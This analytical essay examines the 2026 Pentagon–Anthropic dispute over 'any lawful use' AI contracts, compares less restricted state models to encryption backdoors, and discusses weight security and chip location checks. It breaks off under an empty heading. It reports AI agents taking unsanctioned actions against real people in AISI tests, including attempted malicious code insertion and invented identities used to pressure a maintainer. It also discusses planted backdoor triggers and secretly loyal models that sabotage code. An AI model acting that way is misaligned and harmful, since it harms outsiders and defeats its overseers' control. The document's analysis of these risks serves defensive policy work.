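Neither side of Canada's encryption debate thinks the compromise works. *Is Compromise on Encryption Possible?* (Geist, 2026) reports that police say the encryption provisions barely change what they can already obtain, while nearly two dozen technology companies and industry groups say the provisions put every user at risk. If both are right, Canada would be putting users at risk for very little benefit.

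On 3 December the Senate passed the bill by 58 votes to 6, after rejecting, by 49 to 13, an amendment that would have barred the government from forcing providers to decrypt information or weaken end-to-end encryption. Senator Tony Dean argued both that the amendment would erode the powers police need and that it was unnecessary because the bill does not affect end-to-end encryption. When another senator said it could not be both, Dean replied, "I obviously believe it can." Geist (2026), who recounts the exchange in *I Obviously Believe It Can*, is a critic of the bill, but the senator's objection is sound, because an amendment that only restated the bill would take no powers away from the police.

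Supporters also said that Canada was asking no more of technology companies than the United States does under CALEA. Geist answers that CALEA covers telephone carriers and expressly excludes electronic messaging services, whereas C-22 does not exclude them. Signal, an encrypted messaging service, has told both houses of Parliament that it would leave Canada rather than compromise its product. The bill now returns to the House of Commons, where the government has opposed a Senate amendment that would limit the obligations it can impose to those that are necessary and proportionate.

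## Military demands for all lawful uses

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use AI developers' models without the developers' own limits. This differs from police requests for a way around encryption, which seek access to other people's data. In January 2026 the department decided to put a term allowing any lawful use into all its AI contracts. Anthropic would not accept the term, and the department declared the company a security risk. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether that declaration was legal.

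### What the term changes

A lawful-use term replaces the developer's usage policy, which lists forbidden uses, with the law. Congress and the courts then set the outer limits. The Pentagon also sets some of them, since many rules on weapons and intelligence are departmental policies that it can rewrite.

The term also changes who interprets the limits. Suppose a military command wants a model to pick targets from drone footage, and the developer's policy forbids fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. An officer approves each strike, but takes only three seconds to do it. Under the policy, the developer can argue that this is not a real decision and that the command is breaking the contract. Under a lawful-use term, the use only has to be legal, and the command's own lawyers are the first to judge whether it is. If the work is classified, they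 might be the only people who ever judge it.

The developer cannot object to a particular lawful operation. It can still decline to sign, stop supplying new models when the contract ends, and leave a model's trained refusals in place unless the contract requires removing them.

Even without an "all lawful uses" term, a developer has little power over a model on a classified network. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic could not see the military's prompts to Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security users, and could not alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The military promised to follow Anthropic's usage policy, but Anthropic had no means of checking that it did.

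Dropping such a promise changes little at first. Galligan, in *Backdoors Don't Care Who Walks Through*, expects the change to come later, when Claude refuses a request and an operator replies that the contract allows every lawful use. The operator could then use that term to demand a less restricted model. Whether such a model endangers other users is a separate question.

### From a $200 million contract to a blacklist

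American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for the military was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while both exclusions were in place.

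That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction, and Anthropic gave up most but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the request general policy in a memorandum requiring "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the demand. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security. On 26 February Amodei answered publicly that the company "cannot in good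 conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred every military contractor from any commercial dealings with the company, including work unrelated to the military.

The formal justification came afterwards, in a four-page risk memorandum dated 2 March by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. Hegseth signed the determination the next day. Michael wrote that the risk had grown in stages as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, sought an approval role in operations, turned hostile in the press, and questioned the use of Claude during an active military operation. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation letter, Michael emailed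 Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to OpenAI's published account, the contract permits all lawful purposes but rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scoring. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud, keeps its own safeguards on them, and involves security-cleared staff. After criticism, the two sides added wording in early March against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through commercially bought personal data.

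These limits are weaker than the list of forbidden uses suggests. The clause on weapons applied where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control, so it mostly repeated rules the military had set for itself. OpenAI replied that the contract tied the Pentagon to those rules as they stood at signing. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater". Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk* that Amodei later apologised for the memo.

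Still, the agreement weakens the Pentagon's claim that it cannot work with a supplier that sets limits. The Pentagon accepted written exclusions on the same two subjects from OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. It also accepted safeguards that OpenAI operates itself, which could in principle interrupt a mission more easily than a promise in Anthropic's usage policy.

### Two designations and two courts

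Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. Lin ruled on one on 27 August, and the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled on the other on 25 September.

| | Lin, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252, on national security systems | 41 U.S.C. 4713, on information technology that agencies buy |
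| Who may pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No, because open disagreement over a contract is not sabotage | Yes, because its restrictions could stop Claude from working as needed |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No, it acted on a refused contract term |
| Was the process fair? | No, Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Yes, it got prompt notice and could contest the decision |

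Lin found that the government's reasons kept changing. Michael first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. When it became clear that the company had no such access, government lawyers argued that it might secretly poison a future version. They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining reason was distrust of a company that had publicly criticised the Pentagon, and Lin held that punishing Anthropic for that criticism violated the First Amendment.

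The procedure was also defective. Congress requires the secretary to describe the less drastic measures he considered, but Hegseth's letters to congressional committees did not do so. Pentagon regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it. Lin struck down the designation, blocked the boycott by contractors and stopped most of the agencies from enforcing Trump's ban. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

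Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gave most weight to how Claude behaves. Restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from an overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down and make important operations fail. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority left it to the president and the secretary to balance such risks.

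Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the May hearing, while Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao stressed how unpredictable AI models are. Krumins's (2026) case summary in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* indicates that her dissent concerned the law's definition of a supply-chain risk.

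That definition is the weakest part of the majority's case. The law applied in Washington does not require an adversary, which partly explains the different results. But that law lists sabotage and the malicious introduction of unwanted functions before the broader phrase "otherwise manipulate" a product, and a restriction that Anthropic disclosed and the Pentagon accepted for two years does not much resemble either. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

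The majority's factual evidence is also weaker than it appears. The refusals that government lawyers cited repeatedly in San Francisco happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The argument about the overseas operation began with a remark by an Anthropic executive to a software supplier, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use. However, judges usually defer to the military about what it needs in wartime, and training does make models refuse some requests, even if those refusals seldom matter.

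On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November.

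Until that changes, the Washington designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon. Government lawyers have read the San Francisco designation narrowly. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley, lists their assurances, including that contractors could use Claude for other customers. The government has also kept working with Anthropic elsewhere. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Mythos in April. Two months later, the Commerce Department used export letters to take Anthropic's newest models offline.

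### The Pentagon's case

The argument for requiring the term, and for excluding a supplier that refuses it, has four steps:

1. Elected officials, acting under the law, decide what the military may do.
2. A supplier that forbids a lawful use takes part of that decision for itself.
3. A model that refuses a task in mid-operation, or a supplier that objects to one, can cause the operation to fail and cost lives.
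4. A supplier that insists on such limits is therefore a security risk, and the Pentagon may exclude it.

The first step is right, and Amodei accepted it in the 26 February statement. Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic.

The second step depends on what the supplier does. A company that wants a say in individual operations would take some decisions away from the military, but one that declines to sell would not, because the military can buy elsewhere. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers. Michael stated under oath that Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the exclusions. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander could reasonably see it as a veto.

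Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the third step against Lin's ruling, arguing that it gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful military uses. Thayer filed a brief for the government in Washington. The concern is reasonable, but a lawful-use term does little to address it because signing a contract does not change the model's training. A commander who needs certainty would have to test the model on the intended tasks beforehand, which the Pentagon already does. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, whom Galligan quotes, said in February that Anthropic's safeguards on classified networks had "never been triggered".

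The fourth step justifies choosing another supplier, which neither court questioned, but not forbidding a company that makes army boots from using Claude in its payroll office. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for that part of the order.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's argument also has four steps:

1. The law was written before AI made some kinds of surveillance practical, so a use can be legal only because nobody foresaw it.
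2. Officials often disagree about what is lawful, and courts may reject their view years later.
3. Today's models are not reliable enough for some uses, whatever the law allows.
4. A contract should therefore name the excluded uses and not rely on the word "lawful".

The third step is Anthropic's strongest because a developer knows better than its customers what its model can do reliably. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that in surveillance it might collect more about Americans than the user intended. A developer can properly refuse such uses, just as a brake maker can refuse to certify its brakes for a heavier vehicle. But models improve, so this reason is temporary and supports tests and a review date more than a permanent ban.

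The first two steps are political judgements, on which a company has no special authority, but they may still be correct. Governments have often acted on legal theories that courts later threw out, and a later ruling does little for someone harmed in the meantime. But another company could use the same reasoning to withhold its products from operations that most voters support.

The Pentagon replied that the exclusions were unnecessary. Its spokesman Sean Parnell, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. Its refusal to put the exclusions in writing makes more sense if the two sides were arguing about who would decide what the words meant, because otherwise the Pentagon would have given up almost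 nothing by agreeing.

### Purchased location data

Many phone apps record where their users go, and data brokers sell the records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a person's location history from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in 2021 that it bought location data commercially and did not think the ruling required a warrant for those purchases. It said its staff had searched the American records five times in two and a half years. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to require a court order for such purchases, but the Senate did not pass it.

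Suppose an intelligence unit buys a year of location records covering a million phones in one American city. The records contain no names, but a phone that spends every night at one address and every weekday at a hospital probably belongs to someone who lives at that address and works at the hospital. If an analyst needs an hour per phone to work this out, the whole file would take about 500 working years, so the unit looks only at a few suspects. A thousand copies of a model that needs a minute per phone would finish in about 17 hours, and the unit could then list everyone in the file who visited a psychiatric clinic, a mosque or a protest.

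The purchase is equally legal in both cases. The cost of labour used to protect the other residents, and no statute replaced that protection when the cost fell. This is what Amodei meant when he told Michael that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address".

Under a lawful-use term alone, the unit could go ahead if its lawyers maintained that bought data needs no warrant. A resident who didn't know about the file would struggle to challenge that view in court. Anthropic's exclusion would almost certainly forbid the project, since tracking a whole city is mass surveillance in any ordinary sense. OpenAI's amended wording addresses bought data directly, but it covers only deliberate tracking of Americans, so the unit could say it was looking for one foreign spy and had processed everyone else's records only to find that person.

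Parnell's assurance does not settle the matter either. If the Pentagon considers this project illegal mass surveillance, it could have accepted Anthropic's exclusion without losing anything in this case. If it considers the project legal, it defines "mass surveillance" much more narrowly than most of the people in the file would.

The example supports Anthropic's claim that "lawful" is too weak a limit, but gives less support to the company's chosen remedy. Anthropic's exclusion of mass surveillance did not say how many people make surveillance "mass", so it may or may not have covered a search of 3,000 phones seen near a military base after a bombing. Anthropic also could not see the prompts, so it would probably learn of a breach only from a leak. The unit could instead use another supplier's model or an open-weight one.

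A contract could do better by describing the activity it forbids, such as identifying Americans in bulk purchased data unless a court has approved the search or the search concerns a named suspect. It could also have the Pentagon's inspector general check the logs. The Pentagon's lawyers would have less room to interpret such a clause, and Anthropic would have no part in individual operations. Congress could apply the same rule to every supplier, which would also answer the Pentagon's objection that a private company should not set it.

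## Whether a less restricted model for the state weakens security for everyone

A military customer with a lawful-use term could press a developer for a model that refuses less. In February 2026, just before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic, Galligan compared this to asking a messaging company for an encryption backdoor. Galligan thought Anthropic should refuse for the reason cryptographers have always given, which is that an exception made for one trusted user cannot be limited to that user. Whether the comparison holds depends on what the developer would have to build, because people use "backdoor" for several very different things.

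### Galligan's analogy

Anthropic trains some limits into Claude and enforces others from outside the model while it runs. Galligan treats these limits as the model's security guarantee, comparable to the secrecy a cipher provides. To lift them for one customer, the developer has to build something new, such as a retrained version, a switch that turns off refusals or an installation that skips logging. Other people can then steal it, copy it or demand it. The developer has also shown that its limits are negotiable, which encourages other governments to ask for exceptions.

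Galligan distinguishes two ways a military model can fail. In a reliability failure, the model refuses or hedges when an operator urgently needs an answer. In an integrity failure, someone weakens the model's limits to prevent such refusals, which creates an exception that others can exploit. Galligan accepts that the Pentagon is right to worry about reliability, but thinks the history of encryption shows that integrity failures are more dangerous.

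Some critics are more concerned with reliability. Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) calls technology a "crude instrument" for controlling moral behaviour, because a refusal built into a model takes little account of who is asking. A disease-control agency, for example, has good reason to ask about pathogens. CEPA's *The Battle Over AI Warfare and Surveillance* describes the government's view that restrictions built into the model limit speed and scale. These are good reasons to want an exception for the state, but they don't show that the exception would be safe.

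Galligan concedes one large difference between encryption and a model's limits. A person either has an encryption key or does not, while a model's limits are probabilistic and people already get around them. Galligan thinks this makes exceptions worse, because limits that are already unreliable will fail faster under pressure. But if many people can already get around the limits, giving the state a less restricted model also does less additional harm to security.

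Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at the firm Jones Walker, draw the analogy more broadly in *From Clipper Chips to Claude*. They trace it from the Clipper chip through Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI, and conclude that changing a product's safety design for one powerful user creates vulnerabilities for all users. It is easy to see how this would have happened with Clipper, since every phone would have contained the same chip, but they do not explain how a change to the military's Claude would affect a hospital's Claude.

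Encryption protects its user, while a model's refusals mostly protect other people from its user. If a ministry's version of Claude refuses less, a hospital's own Claude still works exactly as before, and the hospital is worse off only if somebody uses the ministry's version against it.

### Four arrangements called a backdoor

Suppose a military cyber unit wants working exploits from a model that normally refuses to write them. It could ask the developer for any of these:

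- **A contract term.** The developer drops its ban on this use. The model stays the same and still refuses.
- **An account setting.** The developer turns off its safeguards for the unit's account and leaves them on for everyone else.
- **A separate model.** The developer trains a version that refuses less and installs it on the unit's closed network.
- **Hidden behaviour in a shared model.** The developer trains the model that everybody uses to behave differently when it meets a secret trigger.

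The difference between a new contract and a new model also matters legally. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, examines the statute that Hegseth threatened to use. If the government only wanted Claude without the contractual limits, it could argue it was ordering an existing product on different terms. A retrained Claude looks much more like a new product, and the statute does not clearly let the government demand one. Rozenshtein compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused one such request, although the FBI was relying on a weaker law.

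In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee distinguishes a model that merely drops its limits when it reads a password from a secretly loyal model, which covertly works for someone. A secretly loyal model might, for instance, add subtle bugs to code when it detects that it is running inside a government. The Pentagon publicly asked for neither kind of hidden behaviour, but such behaviour is the closest match to a backdoor in a cipher.

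### Testing the five premises

The encryption engineers' case rests on five premises, and they fit the four arrangements unequally.

| Premise | Contract term | Account setting | Separate model | Hidden behaviour in a shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The route adds ways to fail | No, nothing technical changes | Yes, staff can misapply it or monitor it badly | Yes, there is another model to guard | Yes, and outsiders can hardly test for it |
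| It works for anyone with the key | There is no key | Yes, until the developer closes the account | Yes, and nobody can recall a stolen copy | Yes, and a near miss may work too |
| It attracts strong attackers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One failure reaches every user | No | No, the settings of other accounts do not change | Only if someone takes the model and uses it against them | Yes |
| The loss exceeds the gain | Not on security grounds | Depends on monitoring | Depends on custody | Almost certainly |

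A contract term fails almost every test. It may let the military do things that many people would object to, as with purchased location data, but that danger comes from the authorised user, and the term creates nothing for a thief to steal. It affects security only if the state uses it to get one of the other three.

Governments can already get less restricted models through an account setting. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) can turn off developers' cyber filters for its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes July tests in which it did so and also gave the models open internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer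 refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI was entitled to its access, and no theft was involved. The route failed because the model did things AISI had not asked it to do. The encryption engineers never had to consider this danger, because an escrowed key does nothing by itself. The behaviour went on from 25 to 28 July before AISI's general security monitoring detected traffic through an anonymity network. AISI then ended every run within about an hour. Turning the filters off for AISI did not turn them off for anyone else, so the premise about shared systems still fails, but the model's targets included people who had no part in the test.

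Hidden behaviour in a shared model satisfies all the premises, and in one respect it is worse than an escrowed key, because an inexact trigger can activate it, while a cryptographic key with one wrong digit opens nothing. Researchers at Microsoft studied language models with planted triggers and found that partial or garbled versions of the trigger often worked. In some models a single token was enough. The models also tended to memorise the examples used to plant the behaviour, and the researchers could get them to output fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger.

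The researchers built a scanner that uses these traits to reconstruct likely triggers, and tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs the model's weights, so a hospital using a hosted model could not run it, but somebody who stole the weights could. It works best when a trigger always produces the same response, so it might miss a trigger that lifted refusals, since the answers would vary with the question. Ordinary safety training may not help either. Microsoft cites earlier work at Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove planted behaviour.

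A state that only wants exploits for its own cyber unit does not need a hidden trigger, because an account setting gives it the same capability without changing anyone else's model. The main use of a trigger would be to act through other people's copies, and even that is easier with a hosted service. Rescorla points out that the provider can change a hosted model at will and make it behave differently for particular users, who could not see this. This resembles the proposal to add a hidden participant to group chats, and the same objection about trust applies.

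That leaves the separate model, which is what Galligan mostly has in mind. It runs on its own network, so its existence alone doesn't affect other users. The argument holds only if somebody will steal or copy the model, or if making it will lead to more exceptions.

### Outsiders inside Mythos Preview

The best-known evidence is Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which relied on an unnamed source and on documents the outlet had seen. It reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and were still using it two weeks later. Anthropic had announced on 7 April that only selected companies would get the model.

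The group that gained unauthorized access to Anthropic's Mythos model needed little skill to get in. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's past habits, which it learned from data hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the company had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

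The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks, and none of these reports describes stolen weights. It had gained access to a hosted model, and Anthropic could cut off that access. David Lindner, security chief at the firm Contrast Security, was guessing when he told Quiroz-Gutierrez that China must therefore have had access too. He had better grounds for his other point, that a leak was "bound to happen" because thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access.

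Arithmetic supports Lindner on this. If each person with access to the model has an independent 0.1% chance per year of leaking it, through dishonesty or a stolen password, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 10% with 100 people, 63% with 1,000 and 95% with 3,000. The 0.1% is invented, but at any plausible rate the chance of a leak rises steeply as more people get access. A state version used by a team of 50 is therefore much less likely to leak than one that a whole defence ministry can use.

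### How well developers and governments guard weights

Stealing a model's weights is far more serious than stealing a login. RAND (2024) explained in an early study that to run a model, a thief who has the weights needs only computing power and the model's basic architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights. The developer then can't monitor the thief's use or stop it by closing an account. RAND estimated that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and identified at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked permanently.

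RAND also noted some advantages for defenders. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, so a large unexplained transfer should stand out. Most people who work with a model never need to read its weights and can use it through an interface that doesn't expose them.

Anthropic now applies similar ideas. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company decided in April that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Blocking outbound traffic matters most for preventing weight theft, because a thief has to transfer terabytes of data out.

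These measures protect Anthropic's own clusters, but attackers often enter through another company's systems. In October, AI agents reportedly used third-party software to reach Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). A developer should not keep weights on its business systems, but this was the second time in a year that a supplier was the reported way in.

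The security of a copy on a military network would depend on the military. Such networks have vetted staff and little or no connection to the internet, but they are not completely secure. In a government test reported in June, Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified American systems (Constantin, *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, 2026), though it was unclear whether anyone could have exploited them immediately (iTnews, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems*, 2026). The NSA has also lost valuable tools before, including one later used in the WannaCry attack. Once the military has installed a model on such a network, the developer cannot shut the model down or see how people use it.

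Government access is riskier before a model's release, because a thief could get the capability before most defenders have started using it to find flaws in their own systems. Under Executive Order 14409, the government may get a covered model up to 30 days before other partners do. If officials use the model on the developer's machines, this adds logins that could be stolen, and if they receive the weights, it adds a copy that could be stolen.

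Outside testers have already proved to be a weak point. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during cyber tests, all built by one outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the model connected. Anthropic found three of the cases in July but didn't find the fourth, which dated from January, until August.

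### Whether one exception leads to others

Galligan's argument from precedent is more about politics than engineering, and the evidence for it is mixed. Anthropic had already dropped most of its limits for the military and still refused to give up the last two, which counts against the idea that a limit is worthless once the developer has bargained over others. But the Pentagon soon turned its demand on one supplier into a rule for every AI contract.

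The law supports the precedent argument more strongly than Galligan does. Rozenshtein notes that, by default, a company may reject a Defense Production Act order for an item it does not supply. A developer that has never made a less restricted model can use that rule, but once it has built one for the army, it would find it much harder to use the rule to refuse the next agency that asked.

Procurement law could make one exception less likely to lead to another. In *Anthropic and the Pentagon*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue that people who dislike the government forcing companies to accept unsafe uses should strengthen the legal protections around government purchasing. A statute that let a supplier decline to build a special version without losing its other contracts would make each exception a separate decision. It would not bind foreign governments, which could still cite an existing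 version as a precedent.

### One vault and ten

A strong argument in defense of a state version is that developers and some of their partners already use less restricted models. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 runs without cyber safeguards, and that cyber evaluators and some early partners use other models with reduced ones. A thief also doesn't need a less restricted version, because the filters on Fable are separate from its weights and the thief can cheaply train away its refusals. On this view, a dangerous model exists whether or not the army gets one, so a state version adds risk only through extra copies, extra users and weaker custody.

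This is largely right, and a thought experiment shows how large a concession it is. A developer keeps its weights in one vault, which thieves have a 2% chance of robbing in any year. It then lets other institutions keep copies in their own vaults. Robberies are independent, and the numbers are invented.

| Vaults | Chance of at least one robbery in a year |
|---|---|
| One good vault (2%) | 2% |
| One good vault and one weak one (10%) | 12% |
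| Ten good vaults | 18% |
| Nine good vaults and one weak one | 25% |

A thief who steals any copy of a model's weights gets the whole model, so the least secure copy matters most. Adding one poorly guarded copy raises the risk of theft slightly more than adding five well-guarded ones would. A state copy could therefore increase the risk sixfold or hardly at all, depending on who guards it, and we can't tell which just from knowing that the developer already has a copy.

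If the army instead uses the model on the developer's machines, the weights stay in one place, but the army's access adds another way to reach the model. Someone who gains unauthorized access, as the forum group did in April, can use the model for a while but cannot copy the weights.

There is little sign so far of attackers exploiting the less restricted versions. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, and all the cases involved the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. This is mildly reassuring about hosted access, but it is not evidence about copies on closed networks, which Anthropic cannot monitor.

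The reply also assumes that developers will keep unrestricted models. Someone in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, suggested that developers could instead adapt an ordinary model for each safety test and delete the adapted weights afterwards. If they did, a permanent version for the state would be an unusual risk. But a thief could easily retrain a stolen ordinary model, so guarding the ordinary weights would still come first.

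The harm from a stolen model also shrinks with time. Open-weight models have recently matched the cyber abilities of restricted models within about six months, after which a thief could download something similar instead. A state version is therefore most dangerous while it is new, which is also when the military most wants it.

### Designs that reduce the risk

Suppose the cyber unit has a legitimate need for exploits that the public model will not write. The safest arrangement is for the developer to keep the weights where they are and give the unit a hosted account with the relevant safeguards turned off. This avoids creating another site where the weights must be secured, and the developer can close the account if somebody steals access to it.

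The military reasonably objects that a supplier can close its account during a war, and that prompts about operations may be too secret to send to a company. One compromise is a data centre for classified work, where staff with security clearance run the model behind the kind of interface RAND recommended, which returns answers without exposing the weights. The contract could forbid the supplier to suspend service during an operation except after a confirmed theft. OpenAI's cloud arrangement with the Pentagon already does part of this.

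Other limits would apply wherever the model runs:

- **Narrow tasks.** The unit gets exploit writing against approved targets, while biological safeguards stay on. Galligan would also require a person to approve any surveillance or physical attack.
- **Stated scope.** Anthropic now asks outside testers to spell out in every prompt which targets and actions are allowed, and to phrase limits as instructions. "Do not use the internet" remains true if somebody has left a cable plugged in, whereas "you have no internet access" does not.
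- **Live monitoring.** A separate program watches the model's actions and stops a run that leaves its scope. AISI is adding this after July, when it noticed the trouble only from unusual network traffic.
- **Tamper-proof logs.** Nobody in the unit can edit the record of what it asked and what the model did.
- **Expiry.** Access ends on a fixed date unless somebody justifies renewing it.

A developer can enforce an expiry date on an account by shutting off the login, but if the military holds a copy of the model, the developer has to trust it to delete the file. Logs are useful only if somebody outside the unit reads them. Galligan proposes independent review, which the Pentagon's inspector general could carry out. The auditor should check custody of the model as well as its use, by counting the copies and the people who can access them.

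None of these limits would make hidden behaviour in a shared model acceptable. An auditor cannot reliably find a trigger by inspecting the model's weights. A log kept by the state would not record what the trigger did in a hospital's copy, and an expiry date would not remove the trigger from models already in use.

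## Location checks and remote disabling in AI chips

Nobody can revoke a user's access to a downloaded model, but the largest models still need specialised processors. Governments that want some control over these models have therefore considered building it into the chips. The proposals range from chips that can prove roughly where they are to chips that an authority can disable remotely. The engineers' argument against encryption back doors applies to some of these proposals much more than to others.

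### Why exported chips are hard to trace

The United States restricts which AI chips may go to China, but it often loses track of a chip after the first sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes the usual sales routes. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sells some directly to customers and others through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro. A few large distributors supply a much bigger network of small resellers around the world. Nvidia is generally not liable for a later resale unless it knows that the reseller intends to divert the chips.

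Smugglers can also fool an inspector who visits in person. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly filled racks with dummy servers bearing the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers to replace machines they had already shipped. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

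Whoever ends up with AI chips can run any model on them without a developer's filters or monitoring. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed locating exported chips as an unsolved problem, because nobody could tell where a chip was or who owned it after it left the country.

### How a location check works

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
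2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks that the signature came from that particular chip.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance. Other landmarks repeat the test to narrow down the area.

The number is new each time, so an old answer can't be recorded and reused. Each chip holds its own key, which the manufacturer certifies. The landmark's operator learns the result but gains no control over the chip.

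Light travels about 300 km per millisecond. If a chip's signed reply arrives within 1 millisecond of the request, the round trip is at most 300 km, so the chip is no more than 150 km away. Light is slower in glass, so the limit over fibre is about 100 km.

| Reply arrives within | Maximum distance at the speed of light | Maximum distance over fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 150 km | 100 km |
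| 5 milliseconds | 750 km | 500 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |

### What the distance proves

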